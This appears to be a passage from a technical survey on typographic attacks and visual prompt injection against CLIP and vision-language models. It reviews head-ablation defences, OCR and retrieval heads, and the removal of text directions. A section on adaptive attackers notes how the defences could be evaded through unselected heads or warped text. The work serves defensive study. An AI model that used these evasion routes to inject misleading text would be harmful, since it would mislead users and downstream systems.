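The three LLaVA models share an encoder, so most of the improvement at 34 billion parameters presumably comes from the larger language model. It can apparently receive the same misleading vectors and still answer the question it was asked. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made almost no difference. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 made few mistakes even though they are old models, so a sticky note with a single word is no longer a serious test for the best systems.

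### When the word reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where inside CLIP written words take effect. They started with ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and overlaid the name of a wrong class at a random position on each picture. Each picture then had two labels, one for the object and one for the word.

At each layer ℓ they trained two linear probes on the class token's vector h:

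ŷ = wᵀh + b

One probe predicted the object and the other predicted the word written on the picture. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half. At the last layer, it predicted the word from the class token with more than 99% accuracy in every model tested, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

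The researchers also trained probes between the two halves of each layer. Accuracy tended to rise after the attention step and fall after the feed-forward step, for both objects and words. This fits the architecture, since only attention can move information from the patches to the class token. This pattern narrowed the search to attention heads.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the takeover happens only in late layers. Steering typographic circuits in vision transformers reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% with large text on the image, and from 39.4% to 1.6% with small text. Steering worked even when the circuit included only early layers. This result and the one in *Dyslexify* could both be right, because the *Dyslexify* probes examined only the class token. Information about the letters could stay in the patch tokens for several layers before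 any attention head copies it to the class token. If so, the abrupt rise marks when the word reaches the class token, and the encoder may have been processing its letters in earlier layers.

### Scoring and choosing the heads

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention falls on lettering. When the class token gathers information, a head divides an attention of 1 between the patches and the class token itself. The typographic attention score of head i in layer ℓ ignores the class token's share and takes the fraction of the remainder that falls on text:

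T(i,ℓ) = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(t) A*(i,ℓ,t)(x) / Σₜ A*(i,ℓ,t)(x) ]

Here A* is the attention to patch t in image x, and 1(t) is 1 if that patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The outer sum runs over the images. Suppose an image has only two patches, one blank and one with a letter on it. A head gives them attentions of 0.10 and 0.30, with the other 0.60 on the class token. This image adds 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.75 to the head's score.

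The images were 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom edge. In ViT-B, most heads did not attend especially to that region, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. Those few heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's performance began to rise steeply only after the layers containing them.

If the added text is always at the bottom of the picture, a head that always attends there would get a high score without responding to text. The researchers have partial evidence against this for ViT-B's top-scoring head, which gave more total attention to the patches in images with added text, wherever the text was. Ranking images by this total put a random image with added text above a random one without it 88.7% of the time. Some of the errors occurred because the "clean" photographs that attracted the head's attention contained watermarks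 and copyright tags.

High scores alone don't show that a head matters, so the next step tests the heads one at a time:

1. Rank all the heads by score, and start with the highest.
2. Switch off the head's contribution to the class token, along with those of any heads already chosen, and measure accuracy on attacked and on clean images.
3. If accuracy on attacked images doesn't improve, restore the head and go on to the next.
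4. If it does improve, and the total loss on clean images is still below one percentage point, keep the head switched off.
5. Stop when the clean loss reaches that limit, or after ten rejected heads in a row.

This procedure is greedy and never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss a pair of heads when turning them off helps only if both are off. Still, the sets it finds are small, at most 10.1% of a model's heads: 8 of 144 in ViT-B, 29 of 288 in ViT-L and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG.

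### Turning the attack up and down

Switching heads off shows that they matter but not how they work. The ViT-B head described above seems to use the class token as a place to put spare attention, since the class token's attention to itself brings in nothing from the patches. When the picture contains text, the class token in this head attends less to itself and more to the patches.

To test whether this balance controls the attack, the team set the class token's share by hand to a value α and rescaled the patches to fill the rest:

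A^α = [ α, A* · (1 − α) / ‖A*‖ ]

where ‖A*‖ is the total attention on the patches. In the two-patch example, that total is 0.40. Setting α to 0.40, down from 0.60, leaves 0.60 for the patches, so both of their attentions grow by a factor of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The blank patch goes from 0.10 to 0.15 and the letter from 0.30 to 0.45. Setting α to 1 would cut the patches off completely.

Across the attacked images, a larger α in the chosen heads weakened the attack and a smaller α strengthened it. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the equation and the written results agree. In the paper's illustration, a larger α moves a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it from 3.2% firearm and 96.8% banana to 75.4% firearm and 24.6% banana. This is better causal evidence than ablation alone, because the researchers could both strengthen and weaken the attack by changing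 one number in a few heads.

### What the defence gains and loses

On ViT-L, switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading written labels, from 54.4% to 71.0%. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures fell only from 79.8% to 79.5%. The largest drop on any clean set was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on photographs of aircraft.

The main rival is Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui published in 2023. It doesn't touch the image encoder. It learns one extra token by gradient descent and inserts it before the class name in each caption, which moves the captions to where writing in the picture attracts them less. Hufe and colleagues compared the two on ViT-L:

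| Test set | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (attacked) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling (attacked) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (attacked) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100 (clean) | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101 (clean) | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft (clean) | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Neither defense is clearly better: Dyslexify beats Defense-Prefix on two of the three attacked sets but is far behind on the Disentangling photographs, and both Disentangling and PAINT have fewer than 200 pictures. Defense-Prefix also doesn't suit vision-language models like LLaVA, which keep CLIP's image encoder but discard its text encoder, so they have no captions to put a prefix in.

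Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed features instead of heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and selected the features whose average activation was higher on attacked images than on clean ones by a set margin. They then added any features that pointed in a similar direction to those already selected. Switching off the resulting 495 features, about 1% of a dictionary of 49,152, raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. Accuracy on clean ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix performed roughly as well, scoring 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three tests. Using both methods gave 73%, 67% and 88%. They combine well because switching off features changes only the image side, while Defense-Prefix changes only the captions.

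Blurring the text in an image is a simple alternative to all of these methods. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues report a test of this in an appendix, using an ordinary text detector to find what to blur. On attacked ImageNet-100 images, blurring was more accurate than Dyslexify for every encoder size, with 75.1% against 72.2% on ViT-L and 79.6% against 68.8% on ViT-G. It changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.3 points. The researchers reply that blurring adds work for every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once, and that blurring teaches nothing about the mechanism. Both points are fair, but blurring is the better choice for someone who only wants a classifier that ignores written labels.

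Switching off the heads, as Dyslexify does, also makes the encoder worse at reading. Given a picture of a word and a short list of candidates, the normal ViT-L picked the right word 65.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the altered one. Accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 points across all the encoders and both list lengths. So the heads that carry the attack are, at least in large part, the same ones the encoder uses for legitimate reading, which an agent needs. But the altered ViT-H still read 51.3% of the words, down from 63.5%, so other heads must also carry some of the text.

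Such an encoder is better suited to tasks that don't require reading. Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, a model based on ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. A false word in the photograph could make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign. On one melanoma set, added text reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the chosen heads brought it back to 81.4%. Accuracy on photographs without added text rose slightly, to 84.4%. Recovery was weaker on HAM10k, a harder task with seven diagnoses, where accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5% and recovered only to 24.4%. Attacks that add text to dermatology photographs are unlikely today, but medical images often contain writing, such as the "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray.

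### Finding the heads without labelled images

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures, and it tests heads one at a time, which took about six and a half hours for ViT-L with the full training set. It also relies on attention weights, but a head can attend to a patch without carrying much information from it. In 2026, a team at the University of Virginia published two methods that address these problems.

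In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, proposed probing each head with random directions. For a direction u, let Vⱼ be how far the vector that the head would copy from patch j points along u, and let Aⱼ be the head's attention to that patch. The total that arrives at the class token is F = Σ AⱼVⱼ. The method then asks how F would change if the head attended slightly more to patch j, and calculus gives a simple answer:

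∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

where sⱼ is the raw attention score before the head converts its scores into shares. A patch counts only if the head attends to it and it contributes more than the average. Take the same two patches, and suppose that V is 2 for the letter, 1 for the blank patch and 0 for the class token. Then F = 0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.70. The letter gets 0.30 × (2 − 0.70) = 0.39 and the blank patch gets 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.03.

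To calculate the normalised text attribution score, the researchers set negative values to zero, average the values separately over the text patches and the other patches, and divide the text average by the sum of the two averages. In the example this gives 0.39 / 0.42 = 0.93, compared with 0.75 from attention alone. They average the score over many random directions and images, then select any head in the last fifth of the network that scores more than one standard deviation above the others in its layer. The search took 14 seconds for ViT-L on a single GPU, using 1,280 unlabelled photographs with text added at the edges.

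It may seem strange that random directions work at all. The paper explains it as a lottery in which at least one of many random directions will line up with a real concept well enough to show where the text is. Ignoring a safety margin in the formula, the chance that one direction succeeds is about

p ≈ exp( −(r √(4 log N))² / 2 ) = N^(−2r²)

where N is the number of patches and r is the strength of the interfering concepts relative to the text. With 256 patches and r = 0.5, p is 1/16, and 72 random directions give a 99% chance of at least one success. With r = 1, p is about 1 in 65,000, and the same confidence takes some 300,000 directions. The method uses about a thousand per head. The team's answer is that a single head works in a small space with few competing concepts, so r should be low, but they don't measure it. A bigger difficulty is that a head's score is the average over all its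 random directions, and one winning ticket in a thousand would hardly affect an average. The method works in practice, but the lottery probably isn't the reason.

In November, the same group replaced the random directions with learned ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a separate sparse dictionary on the output of each head, so that every feature belongs to one head by construction. They computed the text attribution score for these features and added another measure, the clarity score. It takes the N images that activate a feature most strongly and averages the cosine between their CLIP vectors e over all pairs:

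CS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), for i ≠ j

A feature for Siamese cats has a high clarity score because its images all look alike, while a feature for a printed brand name has a low one because the name appears on unrelated things. Heads whose features have unusually low clarity are therefore likely to be handling text, and finding them requires no labels or added text. The two scores largely identify the same late heads.

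Both papers then apply the α = 1 setting to the selected heads, so that the class token takes nothing from the patches through them. Averaged over five encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, the results are:

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Change on clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | – |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | −0.1 points |
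| Dyslexify, as first reported | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | −0.5 |
| Random directions (July) | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | −0.5 |
| Dictionaries, text attribution | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | −0.4 |
| Dictionaries, clarity | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | −1.0 |
| Dictionaries, clarity, gated | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | −0.2 |

The undefended encoders scored about 51% on Disentangling in the July tests, against 45.6% in November, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, the learned dictionaries have no clear advantage over random directions. The November paper's own checks support this, since ranking heads directly by attribution, with no dictionary, predicted their causal effect at least as well as the dictionary version. The dictionaries are useful mainly because they make the clarity score possible. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 39.4%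 to 86.2%.

The abstract puts the cost on clean pictures at up to 1%, but for ViT-bigG/14 with clarity selection it was 3.3 points. Gating reduces that. For each selected head, Liu and colleagues measured the size φ of its contribution to the class token on text-free photographs, and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gated version suppresses the head on a new image x only if

(φ(x) − μ) / σ > θ

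If a head's contribution has a mean size of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and θ is 1, the head works normally until its contribution exceeds 2.4. This threshold cut the loss for ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also removed some protection, mostly on Disentangling.

### What the heads respond to

The November paper includes controls that the earlier work lacked. In each encoder, it tests switching off 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the selected set. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the encoder. Switching off the clarity-selected heads raised it by between 12.8 and 23.3 points. The selected set beat the best of the 20 random sets in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Switching off random sets also reduced clean accuracy far more. So in CLIP the choice of heads matters,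 and the improvement isn't just a side effect of damaging the encoder.

The team also replaced the real words with scrambled letter shapes. The text attribution score ranked the heads in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, a solid or blank border also produced a fairly useful ranking, so some of the smaller model's "text heads" may attend to the edges of pictures rather than to text. The same worry applies to Dyslexify's score.

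Individual features inside those heads are more selective. When the researchers added 100 different words to photographs, 69% of the text features in ViT-B/16's last layer had the same word on at least half of the ten images that activated them most strongly. The heads seem to collect writing in general, while their features record which word it spells. Those features are the encoder's best candidates for features shared with typed words, but the experiment used only pictures, so it can't show whether they are shared.

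The same test exposed a flaw in the clarity score. If the scoring images contain only five different added words, the score nearly stops working in ViT-B/16 and fails completely in ViT-H/14. The typographic attack itself causes this, because CLIP places unrelated photographs close together when they have the same word printed on them, so a text feature's images look like a tight cluster. The problem went away when the team measured the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions.

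### Attackers who know about the defence

Researchers normally test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such a test infeasible for typographic attacks because they are "inherently non-differentiable". An attacker who changes individual pixels can calculate how each small change affects the output and use this gradient to improve the attack. Words and fonts don't vary in small steps, so they have no such gradient.

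That rules out one way to build an adaptive attack, but an attacker doesn't need gradients. Anyone with a copy of the altered encoder could try many labels and keep the ones that still work. The altered ViT-L still got 29% of RTA-100 wrong, so the attacker would have some failures to start from. Hufe and colleagues warn that someone could craft images to draw more attention from the text heads. This would mainly threaten an unaltered CLIP, since those heads no longer write to the class token in the altered one. An attack on the altered version would naturally target the remaining heads.

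Liu and colleagues are more open about the limits of their method in November. They describe it as a static defence and say attackers could plausibly get round it by targeting unselected heads or by using lettering far from ordinary print, such as warped, faint or handwritten text. Handwriting seems the least worrying of these, since the test sets already contain handwritten notes. None of the papers tried such attacks, so their accuracies are what to expect against an attacker who knows nothing of the defence.

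### Past the class token

Dyslexify's most important limit against visual prompt injection, which Hufe and colleagues acknowledge, is that it stops certain attention heads from writing to the class token but doesn't change what they write to the patch tokens. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, also use the patch tokens, so they would receive nearly the same patch vectors as before, with the image's text still encoded in them.

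An experiment by Westerhoff and colleagues suggests that a robust class token may do little to protect a model built on the encoder. They trained a LLaVA model with a different encoder, which lost only 25 points to the handwritten notes when tested alone, compared with 65 for LLaVA's usual encoder. The new LLaVA resisted the notes no better and did worse on other benchmarks. This result comes from a single training run, and the worse general performance makes it hard to interpret. But the scores for the encoders alone came from the class token or an equivalent summary, which is a poor guide to what the patch tokens contain.

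Many recent vision-language models have no class token, so in July Liu and colleagues in the Virginia group used the first image token as a stand-in to find the text heads, then set those heads' outputs to zero at every position. They tested seven models on RIO-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy on the attacked pictures rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen3-VL models, by 1.5 to 1.7 in Gemma 3 and by 0.2 or less in InternVL3.5. These gains are much smaller than the 15 or 20 points that the same approach adds in CLIP, though Liu and colleagues call them substantial in their abstract.

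It isn't clear that the gains depend on selecting the right heads. In November, Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads in Gemma 3 12B with one random set of the same size. The random heads scored 51.8% on the easy questions, against 51.7% for the selected heads. They also did as well on the medium questions and fell behind only on the hard ones, by 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their selection is better in full vision-language models. The effect is at least statistically solid in Qwen3-VL 8B, where correct answers on the easy questions rose from 2,349 to 2,416 out of 3,166.

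With its selected heads switched off, Gemma 3 12B still gave the misleading written word as its answer to 47.4% of the easy questions, compared with 48.4% before. Text in these encoders may pass through too many heads for switching off a few to matter, or the language model may be able to put the words together from whatever traces of the letters remain.

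## How a language model reads text in an image

To read text in an image, the language model has to turn image tokens back into words. Enough information about the letters can reach it to do this even when researchers switch off text-reading heads in the image encoder. Some of the language model's attention heads attend to the printed characters while the model writes them out. Researchers call these OCR heads, after optical character recognition, the standard name for reading text in images.

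Language models have attention heads that do something similar with typed text, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024 as retrieval heads. If a long document contains the sentence "the passkey is 1234" and a user asks for the passkey, these heads attend to the 1 as the model writes 1, then to the 2 as it writes 2. If the same heads also copy digits printed in an image, then printed and typed words share a circuit, regardless of how closely their features align.

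### Finding the heads

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, adapted the test for retrieval heads to pictures. They rendered long documents as sets of 2 to 12 images and recorded a box around each character of the answer. A patch counts as an evidence patch if it overlaps one of these boxes enough (the shared area has to be more than a tenth of the area the two cover together). The model then answers the question, and for every token it writes, the researchers check which position each head attends to most. The head scores a hit if the token belongs to the correct answer and that position is an evidence patch:

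OCR score = answer tokens with a hit / all answer tokens

Suppose the passkey is 1234 and each digit is one token. If a head attends most to an evidence patch while the model writes 1, 2 and 4, but to the question while it writes 3, the head scores 3/4 = 0.75. Baek and colleagues ran 1,200 examples through Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. They classified a head as an OCR head if it scored above 0.1 on average and in at least a tenth of the examples.

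The test for typed text is stricter because a retrieval head has to attend to the same token the model is writing, so attending to the 1 while writing 4 doesn't count. With images, attention to any evidence patch counts, so a head that attends to the first digit throughout gets a perfect score. This may be one reason the researchers found 91% more OCR heads than retrieval heads on average. Still, OCR heads do respond to particular characters. When the passkey was a single character, "1" and "i" had four of their top five heads in common, and "9", "g" and "q" had three.

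Attention shows where a head looks but not whether the model needs it, so the researchers also masked the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind. They used questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) and questions about typed passages (HotpotQA), with these F1 scores:

| Heads masked | Qwen2-VL-7B, scanned | Qwen2-VL-7B, typed | InternVL2-8B, scanned | InternVL2-8B, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 48.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 |
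| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 47.5 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 25.7 |

InternVL2 cleanly separates the two abilities in this test. Qwen2-VL doesn't, because disabling its retrieval heads lowered its score on scanned documents by 8 points more than disabling random heads did. The abilities also overlapped when Qwen2-VL reasoned in writing about text in images. Its top ten retrieval heads had an average OCR score of 0.29, but its top ten OCR heads had an average retrieval score of only 0.01. Some heads that copy typed text are therefore also involved in reading text in images, but the strongest OCR heads hardly copy typed text.

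### The dispute over shared heads

To measure the overlap, Baek and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either:

J = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|

It was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B, and they concluded that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B transcribe text, tables and formulas in full, instead of answering a question about them. A head scored only if its attention peaked on the image patches for the characters the model was writing. They identified retrieval heads separately, using only typed documents, and compared the 20 top-scoring heads from each test. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. The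 model has 336 heads, so about one shared head would be expected by chance. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the lists shared 15, 15 and 13.

They also switched off each set of heads and tested the other ability. Switching off Qwen2-VL-2B's top 20 retrieval heads raised its error in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62. This error is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the transcript or the correct text, whichever is longer. Switching off its top 20 transcription heads cut its recall of a sentence hidden in a typed document from 0.91 to 0.36.

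Switching off 20 OCR heads in the newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, left typed retrieval intact, so the researchers raised the number to 27, which is about the same share of its 448 heads as 20 was of the older model's. Recall then fell from 1.00 to 0.41 with the table heads off and to 0.34 with the formula heads off, but only to 0.97 with the plain-text heads off. A banner is closer to plain text than to a table, so for Qwen3-VL this half of the evidence about injection is weak.

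The same pattern could appear if the shared heads matter for vision in general. To test this, Huangfu and colleagues switched off those heads in Qwen2-VL-2B and asked the model whether certain objects were present in photographs. Accuracy fell by at most 0.56 points, not significantly more than when they switched off random heads. However, this test removed only 12, 15 or 6 heads, while the damaging ablations above removed 20, so it is weaker evidence against a general role in vision than the small drop suggests.

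Much of the disagreement about overlap comes from the choice of measure. Huangfu and colleagues also selected heads with the same 0.1 thresholds as Baek and colleagues, which gave them 31 retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-2B. Their percentages imply these sets:

| Content | OCR heads | Of these, also retrieval heads | Jaccard similarity | Shared among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 13 | 12 (92%) | 0.38 | 13 |
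| Tables | 16 | 15 (94%) | 0.47 | 17 |
| Formulas | 7 | 6 (86%) | 0.19 | 15 |

For text, 12 of the 13 OCR heads are also among the 31 retrieval heads. The Jaccard similarity is still only 12/(13 + 31 − 12) = 0.38, slightly above the 0.347 that Baek and colleagues took as a sign of separation. Jaccard similarity is low whenever one set is much larger than the other, even if the larger set contains nearly all of the smaller one.

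The same arithmetic changes how to interpret the similarity score for the larger Qwen model. In Baek and colleagues' results, the OCR set is the larger one, by 91% on average. If that ratio holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, a similarity of 0.347 means that about three-quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads. For InternVL2-8B, the figure would be about a third. So the two papers largely agree about Qwen's retrieval heads, and InternVL2 looks like a real exception, as it did in the masking tests.

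That doesn't fully explain the conflict. Baek and colleagues masked 20 OCR heads in Qwen2-VL-7B with little harm to its performance on typed questions, whereas masking the same number crippled typed retrieval in the 2B model. Twenty heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and the results from Qwen3-VL-2B show that a few extra heads can matter a lot. The tasks also differ. Transcribing a page character by character is very close to copying, while answering a question mostly requires finding the right place. Running both procedures on one model would show how much of the conflict remains.

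A third group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), found substantial sharing in larger models. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, they hid the same sentence in long documents, sometimes typed and sometimes rendered as an image. They scored each head by how much attention flows from the question's words to the hidden sentence, minus the attention when the question is just "N/A". In six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the top 5% of heads for typed and rendered sentences overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 51% for typed sentences and ordinary pictures. By this measure, rendered words are more like typed words than like other images, although the method finds heads that locate a passage and provides less evidence about heads that copy it.

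Many of these heads probably formed before the model learned to process images. Of the 58 top heads for typed retrieval in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also top heads in Qwen3-8B, the related model that takes only text. That earlier origin would explain why the model relies on heads that copy typed text when it reads printed text in an image.

Comparisons of whole circuits show much less overlap. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared typed and pictured versions of five tasks, including a sum that was either typed or printed on a white image. They counted individual neurons as well as attention heads, and most components had to matter at the same position in the prompt to count as shared. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was near zero where the model processes the image or its typed equivalent, and 38% at the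 position where it produces the answer.

However, when the researchers swapped the answer-producing parts of the two circuits, both circuits still worked about as well. So two circuits can do the same job with mostly different components, and a low overlap doesn't show that a model handles text in an image differently from typed text.

### Swapping what a head carries

Overlap counts don't show what information the shared heads pass on. An attention head multiplies value vectors, which carry the information from each position, by attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes. Huangfu and colleagues separated the two with value patching, which changes the values while keeping the weights fixed.

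They made pairs of images that differ in a single character. In one pair, image A reads "Sample 007 Score = 3" and image B has an 8 in place of the 3. The model reads both correctly. The researchers run it on image A up to the point where it is about to write the 3, and then change the output u of each shared head:

u′ = u + Σⱼ αⱼ(Vⱼᴮ − Vⱼᴬ), summed over the patches j that contain the digit

Here αⱼ is the head's attention to patch j when the model reads image A, and Vⱼᴬ and Vⱼᴮ are the values at that patch for the two images. The head therefore gives each patch the same attention as before but picks up an 8 instead of a 3.

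The result is a shift in the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Before the swap, the score for 8 was 11.875 below the score for 3. Afterwards it was 6.750 below, a shift of 5.125 towards the 8. A difference of x in logits makes one token eˣ times as likely as the other, so the 3 went from about 144,000 times as likely as the 8 to about 850 times. Across all the pairs, the average shifts were:

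| Content | Shared heads, correct patches | Random heads, correct patches | Shared heads, other patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (184 pairs) | 4.48 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Tables (105 pairs) | 2.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Formulas (128 pairs) | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Every pair shifted towards the swapped-in character. This is good causal evidence that the shared heads carry a printed character's identity from its patches to the output, and don't just mark its location. But they aren't enough to determine the output, because the swap never changed which token the model ranked first. Other heads and the earlier layers still received the original 3.

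The last column is less impressive than it looks because replacing the values at distant patches could hardly have had an effect. The two images differ in only one character, so those values are nearly the same in both, and the heads give those patches little attention anyway. Both images in a pair also contain print, so the experiment doesn't test whether the heads carry print and typing in the same form. Putting the value of a typed 8 into a head that is reading a printed 3 would test that.

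### Pointing the heads at a bird's wing

If OCR heads can carry a digit, they may also be able to carry things that aren't text. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked for OCR heads by their output instead of where they attend. They placed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. They converted each head's output directly into probabilities over the vocabulary and recorded the probability of the correct word. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. Ablating the top 10% destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while ablating the same number of random late-layer heads did less harm.

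The researchers then forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to other parts of a picture. When the heads attended to a patch showing the word "bike", the model wrote "bike". It wrote "feathers" when they attended to a bird's wing, and "branch" when they attended to a branch. In ordinary use, the user's request seems to determine where the heads attend. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the same two heads attended to a subtitle when the user asked for a transcription, and to a cartoon mouse when the user asked which animal was in the picture.

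Forcing attention one patch at a time is slow, so Feucht and colleagues combined the heads into a single matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the top 10% of heads

For each head, W_V maps whatever the head attends to into a value, and W_O maps that value into the head's output. Multiplying an image token's vector by L therefore approximates what all these heads would output if they attended to it. The resulting words were sensible even for image tokens that had just entered the language model. This is compatible with the modality gap, because image tokens can lie far from typed tokens and still contain, in a regular form, the information needed to name what they show.

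The researchers also applied an approximate inverse of L to the vector that the model uses to output the word "iPod", which gave them the matching direction in the image tokens. When they subtracted the direction for "ant" from a photograph's tokens and added the one for "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a green plant stem. Words and pictures have different directions, and these heads seem to convert one into the other. This helps to explain why, in the search for shared features, Rajaram and colleagues did no better steering LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with output-word vectors than with random ones. Feucht and colleagues also got weaker results when they skipped the translation through L.

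Earlier work found 11 "filter heads" in Qwen3-1.7B, the language model inside Qwen3-VL-2B, that pick out the items in a typed list that fit a request. Six of them are also among the top 10% of OCR heads, where about one would be expected by chance. This suggests that the model reads a banner with a fairly general mechanism, which puts into words whatever the current request calls for, whether that is a printed price, a mouse or an item in a typed list.

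### Removing the text directions

Steinberg and Gal worked on the residual stream instead of on heads. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and used an image-editing model to paint out the text. At each layer ℓ, they subtracted the activations for the edited photograph from those for the original:

Δhℓ = hℓ(original) − hℓ(text painted out)

From 315 such photographs, they calculated the principal components of the differences, which are the directions along which the differences vary most. To suppress reading, they removed the first N components p from the activations of every token, in both the image and the typed text:

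h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ, for i = 1 to N

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (4, 1, 3) for a photograph with a sign and (1, 1, −1) after the sign is edited out. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. If the differences for other photographs lie along the same line, the first component is (3, 0, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The original photograph's activation has 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 units in this direction, and removing them leaves (1.12, 1, −0.84). The edited photograph's activation has −0.2 units, and removing those leaves the same result. Later layers receive the same activation for both photographs, but the removal has also changed the activation for the one without text. If the model uses this direction for other information, that information is removed too.

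At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the differences. Painting over random areas without text instead reduced this to 12.3%, and removing the directions learned from those edits lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points, so the result isn't a by-product of the editing. The 72.9% describes the differences, not the activations as a whole. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) analysed the raw activations of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, on photographs with a number written on them. The first component of those activations accounted for about a third of the variation at layer 10 and a quarter at layer 14.

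To test whether the directions apply to text in general, Steinberg and Gal took those learned from everyday photographs (EgoTextVQA) and removed them while the models read a mixed set of text images (OCRBench) and infographics (InfoVQA). The table gives the largest fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from intervening at a single layer:

| Model | Layers most sensitive on photographs | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
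|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16–20 of 36 | −69.6 | −30.8 | −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8–15 and 25–26 of 28 | −62.4 | −20.0 | −72.0 |
| Phi-4 | 3–9 of 32 | −44.3 | −4.0 | −18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2–3 of 36 | −75.3 | −69.0 | −29.0 |

The directions transfer, but unevenly. Phi-4 lost only 4 points on OCRBench. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer was layer 18 on photographs, layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on infographics, so a monitor on a single layer could miss some kinds of text.

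Steinberg and Gal call the sensitive layers a routing bottleneck, where the text becomes usable to the rest of the model, and attribute its position to architecture. The single-stage models, Phi-4 and InternVL, read text in early layers. They think DeepStack's extra image features delay reading until the middle layers in Qwen3-VL. That explanation is weakly supported, because all their DeepStack models come from one family, and the smallest is about as sensitive in layers near the end as anywhere else. Du and colleagues also found hints that Qwen3-VL makes little use of those extra features for reading.

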